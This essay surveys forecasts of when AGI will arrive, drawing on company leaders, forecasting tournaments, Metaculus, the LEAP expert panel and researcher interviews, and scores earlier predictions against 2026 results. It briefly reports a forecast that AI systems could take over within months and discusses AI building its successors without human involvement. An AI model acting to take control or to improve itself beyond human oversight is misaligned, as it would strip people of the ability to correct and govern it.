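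Amodei now talks less about a date than about a process already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. On 30 November, in a passage quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he wrote that models might be able to build their successors without any human involvement "in the near future".

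The investor Nathan Benaich is more cautious about the same trend. His yearly review of the field, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development on models in August, up from under 1% in February. People still chose the tasks and supervised the work, and in Benaich's view nobody had yet demonstrated AI that keeps improving itself without them.

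Some of the early dates come from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. That May he predicted, "without much confidence", that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. He had previously thought it was 30 to 50 years away. Yoshua Bengio gave a similar range that summer. Their range runs from 2028 to 2043, and its far end is close to the 2047 that published researchers gave for HLMI that autumn.

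According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thought in November 2026 that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In the same week, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the field's leading researchers, said he now expected superintelligence by 2030.

### Has AGI already arrived?

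A dated prediction is hard to judge if the date comes and nobody can say whether the predicted event has happened. This problem arose when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) about why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When one of them asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept for the company's mission and spirit.

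Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim. The first smartphone started the smartphone era even though few people owned one, and Astra might similarly turn out to have started an era without being AGI itself. But AGI Society quotes a stronger claim from an interview with Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Jensen Huang was blunter, writing three days after the release that getting from ChatGPT to Astra had taken only four years and that AGI had arrived (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, also on Huxiu). TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had said much the same before, and its writer suspected him of trying to sell chips.

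Since neither man had named a test, AGI Society, which represents researchers who have worked on general intelligence for decades, compared Astra with tests that others had proposed. Some are very practical. The Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and the Employment Test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid for. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI companies, pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. AGI Society found good evidence on some of the abilities proposed as signs of general intelligence, but no direct evidence on others, because nobody had tested Astra on them.

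Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small unfamiliar worlds in which a player must work out the rules and the goal. It scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, and 62.7% with the standard software that every company's models use. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The organisation behind the test did not call Astra AGI, and had warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

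Astra did less well on tasks that resemble office work than on mathematics. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates business processes. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the office results are the relevant ones, and they fall short of a clear pass. 虎嗅网 adds that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

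虎嗅网 also argues that the dispute proves AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would dispute real AGI. This doesn't follow, since people who define AGI differently will disagree no matter how capable the machine is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, by their own standard, declared AGI in 2023, three years before Huang did.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra in his own work. He told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark. Goertzel is unusually able, so he is crediting Astra with a lot even as he criticises it.

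### Those who welcome it and those who warn

People who expect AI to arrive early have disagreed from the start about whether that is good news. Moravec looked forward to machines that would succeed humanity as its children. Kurzweil hopes to merge with them and live much longer. Vinge gave his essay the subtitle *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era* and feared that people might not survive. Good expressed both attitudes in one paper. He opened by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, then added his warning about keeping it docile.

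Amodei called for slower progress in an essay where he also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments try to reach a worldwide deal. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed the call on the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

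The *AI 2027* team predicts earlier dates than almost anyone else who publishes full probability curves, but it is trying to keep those predictions from coming true. In July 2026 the team proposed an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence would bring.

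By December they wanted companies to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible. Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Lifland estimated that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years.

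## Forecasting panels and interviews

The *AI 2027* team revises its dates every few months and explains each change, but it consists of a few people who mostly share an outlook. Forecasting panels use larger and more varied groups. Their organisers also collect written reasons and go back to the same people months later, and they state in advance what would settle each question. They put identical questions to specialists and superforecasters, and sometimes to the public, so wording can't explain differences between the groups' answers. Interviewers get fewer answers and hardly any probabilities, but they can ask people to explain what they mean.

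### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams through four stages, and the organisers designed the contest to reward accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These rewards work well for events a year or two away, but badly for events in 2100, because few of the participants will be alive to receive them.

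Rose Hadshar and the institute have published the results on AI timelines. One question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. Naming a judge avoids arguments about how to define AGI, though someone else would presumably have to judge for 2100. A second question required a single "advanced AI" system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

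| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Advanced AI, 50% year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 5% and 95% years | 2035 and 2120 | 2029 and 2097 | 2029 and 2100 |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

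The superforecasters were more doubtful throughout, and the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament. But only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and just five of those experts specialised in AI.

The last row comes from a follow-up survey that the institute sent out after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, whereas a straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2070. The stricter definition probably explains much of the difference. The respondents also differed, since 78 superforecasters answered the follow-up, and the about 30 who had answered the Bostrom question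 may have been the ones most interested in AGI.

In the follow-up, the institute also asked twice for the chance that world output would, in some year, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. One question, which called this "transformative AI", had a deadline of 2070, and the other had a deadline of 2100. A later deadline can't lower the probability, yet the superforecasters' median fell from 3.8% to 3%, and the AI specialists' median fell from 15% to 5%. Perhaps the first wording made people think about machines and the second about economic history. A good forecasting record does not prevent the kind of wording effect that AI Impacts found among AI researchers.

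The written reasons are more informative than the medians. One team attributed its disagreement to how far back its members looked. Those who expected AGI soon were extrapolating from the models of the past year or two, while the others were thinking of about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Several teams doubted that more computing power would be enough without a new method, as many respondents to the AAAI survey did three years later.

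Some teams also argued from other people's forecasts. One cited Ray Kurzweil, the website Metaculus and a well-known report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and suggested deferring somewhat to these forecasters because they had thought about the subject for longer. Another passage quoted the AI Impacts survey. Using other forecasts this way is sensible, but it means that a tournament result close to a survey result does not independently support the survey.

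Practised forecasters also disagree with one another. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a separate forecasting group, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, whereas the superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by then. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Samotsvety used a Turing test as its standard and ChatGPT had appeared between the two forecasts. Still, anyone who wants to defer to forecasters has to choose which ones. Short-term results do not make the choice easier, since superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

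### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone make a forecast and revise it whenever they like. Its main question on this subject, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), asks when someone will have built, tested and publicly announced such a system.

The rules require a single piece of software to do everything on a list of tasks that at least some humans can do. One is a two-hour Turing test in which the judges may send text, images and audio and try to identify the machine. A single demonstration is enough if the site's administrators think the test was well designed. Another requirement is general robotic ability, according to the copy of the rules on Longterm Wiki.

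An AI that could do every desk job but no plumbing would therefore fail, at least until someone gave it a robot to control. But the machine does not have to be cheap or to beat the best human at anything. The date also depends on somebody running the test. A company with a capable system might see little reason to hire judges for a two-hour imitation game, in which case the question would stay open after the capability existed.

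Around the summer of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was November 2030, and the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had made forecasts. The median for a less demanding "weakly general" system was September 2027.

The median has moved both earlier and later. It was 2040 in October 2022 and April 2030 by about early 2025, according to an earlier copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In October 2025 it was October 2033, and by the summer of 2026 it was within about seven months of the early 2025 figure. Daniel Kokotajlo's dates also moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. He and the Metaculus forecasters were following the same news, so these similar shifts are better evidence of a change in mood than of two separate discoveries. The middle half of the range narrowed from eleven and a half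 years in the early 2025 copy to eight and a half in the summer of 2026, because its early end moved later and its late end moved earlier, each by about a year and a half.

Metaculus forecasts are not always consistent with each other. Users expected the first superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI by a median of 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general system. This may be because medians don't add exactly and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. Or perhaps many of them imagine a superintelligence that cannot yet handle a robot, in which case the forecasts would be consistent.

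Metaculus users are also volunteers who chose the question, and the site will not close it until 2199 unless the event happens first, so a bad answer will not hurt anyone's reputation soon. The play-money prediction market Manifold has a question with the same rules, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has shown an expected date of 2036. That date is a mean, not a median, and comes from only 23 traders.

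### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Every month the institute sends questions to AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer the questions. Many of the public respondents had been unusually keen participants in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the population.

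Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

In the first wave of its survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute asked the same people again in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers.

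The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown the small rise in the averages, but not that over a quarter of these respondents had changed their minds substantially in nine months.

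### What the panel means by AGI

In the eighth wave the institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

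A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. It raises the standard from very good professionals to the best, and drops the cost limit. The longer definition in the main text is safer to use because the institute links its results to it and it is the only one precise enough for panelists to apply.

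This machine is easier to build than HLMI because it needs no physical skills and does not have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. But it is harder to build in that it must outperform strong professionals in every such occupation.

Panelists forecast AGI indirectly. They gave the probability that more than half of the LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this agreement if it happened. As with Bostrom in the tournament, people judge the outcome instead of using a test. The panel runs for only three years, so someone would have to reassemble it to judge most of the possible dates. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 might also answer 2050, because they think stubborn colleagues will not admit it exists until then.

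Questions about other people's judgments are easy to misread. In an earlier wave, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported those shares as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. titotal described the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, so the 20% is not an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. The institute corrected its report, as a reader noted in a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this error because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, not the size of that majority.

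### Turning the answer into a single forecast

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", and the institute's own heading comes close to doing so. But the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that nothing happens this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

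by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%

by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional forecast therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line puts the date at about 2057. The real curve is probably steeper at the start of that period, because the yearly chance falls as the dates get later, which would make the date slightly earlier.

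The 2057 date is also approximate because the 80% and the 50% are medians of separate answers, and the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three panelists think AGI has a 99%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century. If it does, they give it a 20%, 50% and 90% chance respectively of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall probabilities for 2050 are about 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%.

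In that example, the person who most doubts AGI also expects it soonest if it comes, which would be odd. If the doubter instead gives 20% for the early date and the believer gives 90%, the overall probabilities are 6%, 40% and 89%, and the median is 40%. Most panelists probably resemble this second group, so the shortcut should be roughly right. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

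A 50% year of 2057 is ten years later than the 2047 that AI Impacts reported for HLMI, even though LEAP's definition doesn't require the machine to have a body and its panelists answered two and a half years later, after much faster progress. Some of the gap may come from the different respondents, since LEAP includes economists and policy specialists. The wording may also have contributed, because the institute asked about "every" occupation, and AI researchers have given far later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Requiring most of a panel to agree also adds some delay.

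### Software first, everything else much later

In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The superforecasters' year was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The experts therefore expected AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably within four years, but thought it would take another two decades or more before most of the panel accepted that AGI existed. They differ here from the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has the second step taking months.

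In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that advanced AI would arrive fourteen years later than experts did, but in 2026 they predicted that AGI would arrive three years earlier than experts did. The two questions described different machines and the groups had different members, but both groups answered the same question each time, so wording is unlikely to explain the reversal. Superforecasters may revise their forecasts faster when the evidence changes. They also had a larger error to correct, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had underestimated recent progress by more than the experts had.

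In its next two waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about dangers and benefits and published no new date for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the wave of June and July 2026, in which panelists had to assume rapid AI progress by 2030. Even then, the median expert expected the rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Growth of 5% would be an enormous change but far from a singularity, so these experts seem to doubt that even rapid AI progress would lead to one.

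### Interviews with 25 researchers

That second half depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 40- to 60-minute interviews on the subject, held in August and September 2025. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were at universities, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits.

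Most of the 25 interviewees expected AI to write code first, then carry out experiments under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 (20 + 16 − 25) did both. A yes-or-no survey question about whether they believed in an intelligence explosion could not have recorded both views.

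Company researchers mostly thought the path to automated research was clear and required only gradual improvements, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself and that managers encouraged these discussions. One academic said that raising the subject at a university meant being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

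The participants gave several explanations for this divide. One was that people at the companies had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another, which would be a reason to trust their expectations. Others were that believers tend to leave universities for the companies and that the companies have to impress investors, which would be reasons to discount those expectations. The four former employees provide a check, because they had seen the work from inside and no longer drew a salary for it. Their views were mixed, although one would expect them to have stayed confident if inside knowledge alone explained the confidence. But four people are too few to settle the matter, and some of them may still own shares.

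The division is also imperfect. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a company researcher expected gradual change and disliked "all or nothing" talk about it. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. Some people would already call that automated AI research.

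Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and usually thought that having the ideas would be harder to automate. Many called the missing ability creativity. Two were more precise, saying that a machine can already produce plenty of ideas but has difficulty telling which are good. These explanations lead to different expectations, because engineers can improve a machine's judgement where experiments quickly show whether an idea works, which happens often in AI research but seldom in drug development. A questionnaire loses this kind of detail. If AI Impacts had been able to interview its respondents in this way, it might have learned why they put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the automation of all tasks.

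Percentages from the interviews deserve little weight. Ten participants came through personal contacts, recommendations from other participants, or a training programme in AI safety, and many of the rest had written about self-improving AI or presented at workshops related to it, so people who worry about the subject were more likely to be interviewed. The counting is also imprecise. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of 25 participants expected the companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use, but report in the results that only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. A single author identified the themes, and Claude sorted participants into the categories used in the charts.

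A professor in China told the interviewers that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did. Both could be true despite the apparent conflict, since machines might match people at every task without an intelligence explosion. One professor's impression is also weak evidence of what people in China think.

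Some participants offered predictions that others can check. One company researcher planned around the time horizon doubling every four months and thought about five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a full working week. At that rate, five doublings take 20 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2027.

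## How past predictions compare with what happened

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years, or by 1985, machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", which is close to the strict definition of HLMI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, but that date also passed without one.

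These misses gave AI forecasting its poor reputation, and all of them were too optimistic. Since 2022, however, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming, while they have more often overestimated progress in robotics and AI's effect on jobs.

### A collection of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, and that current forecasts probably had the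 same faults as the failed ones.

They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded how each person reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared four groups instead.

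| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and AGI researchers look more like futurists than like the rest of their profession. The numbers are small, and they measure optimism, not accuracy. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except the last, though a cluster of 27% is not very striking.

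The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 47 years away, so the failed predictions from that period were bound to be ones that predicted a fairly short wait. The database also seems to count Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists, most of whom expected a long wait, as one prediction.

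The theoretical part of the paper has held up better. People become good at judging things when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who gives a date for human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress that comes from steady work, which managers can schedule, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was then unsolved and was proved fourteen years later. They doubted that anyone could predict how long a proof would take, and thought the problem's age suggested that one was not close.

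### Milestones from the large surveys

The AI Impacts surveys asked about many narrower tasks, and those forecasts can be scored. In 2023 Grace and colleagues called a task feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore become feasible before anyone demonstrates it. Nobody has run the exact tests the surveys describe, so several of the achievement dates below are judgements.

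| Task | Survey | 50% year | Achieved by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Write a bestselling book | 2016 | 2049 | No clear case |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | About 2050 | By 2026 |
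| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2022 | About 2027 | About 2023 |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | By 2026 |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | No |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | November 2026, with a mathematician's guidance |

If the forecasts were sound, AI should do about half the tasks before their 50% year and half after it. By the end of 2026, that year had come for three of these nine tasks, and AI had done two of them on time, about as expected. More surprisingly, AI had also done four of the other six, including two mathematics tasks more than twenty years early. Nine tasks picked from a longer list can't give a reliable error rate, especially when several depend on the same advances in language models.

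Some of the errors were about what AI could already do. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. Respondents who said in 2022 that simple programming was a few years away may not have known what that year's best models could do.

The biggest miss concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next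 day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

To see how surprising this was, take the simplest curve that reaches 50% after 27 years, the one in which the chance of the problem staying unsolved halves every 27 years. The chance of a solution within the first three years is

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%.

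The respondents' real curve had a different shape, but 7% is a reasonable guide. Events with that probability should happen now and then, so this one counts against the forecast but doesn't prove it unreasonable.

How much credit AI deserves for the proof is debatable. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. Someone who thinks the survey meant an AI working alone could therefore decline to count the proof. The same report contrasts the proof with more than 370 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The problems involved are less famous, but the results make it hard to argue that AI contributes to research mathematics only when an expert guides it.

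### Competition mathematics and the 2022 tournament

The forecasting panels also expected progress in mathematics to take longer than it did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The superforecasters' median forecast for a gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

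The outcome badly surprised both groups, but it surprised the experts less, since they had given it about 3.7 times as much probability (8.6% against 2.3%). This is only modest evidence in the experts' favour because it comes from a single question.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the gold medal as a correct prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about superintelligence. It was published by AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that uses AI models to check its verdicts. In a public disagreement with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold medal at "at least 16%", against Christiano's 8%. He deserves credit for the higher number, but he had not predicted that it would happen, and a scorecard with only "hit" and "missed" cannot record the difference.

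### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most closely watched measure of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% or 80% chance of success.

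A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, often several times shorter, so a forecast of one can't be checked against a measurement of the other. Both figures measure how long tasks take people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

The clearest forecast of the 80% horizon comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Institute noted in its report that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Most of the growth the panel expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed.

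The forecast itself suggests what went wrong. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings,

and the panel allowed a little over eight months for them, or about seven months per doubling. That is almost exactly the long-run average of 210 days that ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives for the 50% horizon. By his estimate the doubling time had already dropped to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The panel may have got its number some other way, but it forecast a return to the old pace when the recent pace was much faster.

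Forecasts of the 50% horizon have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that very fast progress would bring it to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

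Cotra's original number, from January, now looks rather good, and seems to have been closer than she believed in March. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers can be checked, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The comparison with her number is inexact because the new tasks differ from METR's old set, which METR had warned could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

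The length of the time horizons is much less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

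The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone extrapolating from the early gains would have had reason to expect a slowdown, but the doubling time got shorter.

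METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are more like new contractors than staff who know the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon with data on research work inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as what OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as what Google observed. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were over 100. Some of Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from other test scores, which could explain part of the gap, but errors in timing people could hardly produce a factor of 33.

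METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but difficult where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

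### How the cautious forecasts have done

The 2016 Stanford panel looked ahead to 2030, so most of its predictions can't be judged yet. Its forecast that software would not replace radiologists has held up so far. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures cited by AI Forecast Ledger. The increase shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well software reads scans, which is what he predicted.

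The panel was too optimistic about cars. It wrote that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace", but ten years later driverless taxis ran in only a limited number of cities. Its most important mistake was to assume that each application would continue to need its own specialised research. By 2023 a single language model could translate, write essays and program, though nobody had built it specifically for any of these tasks.

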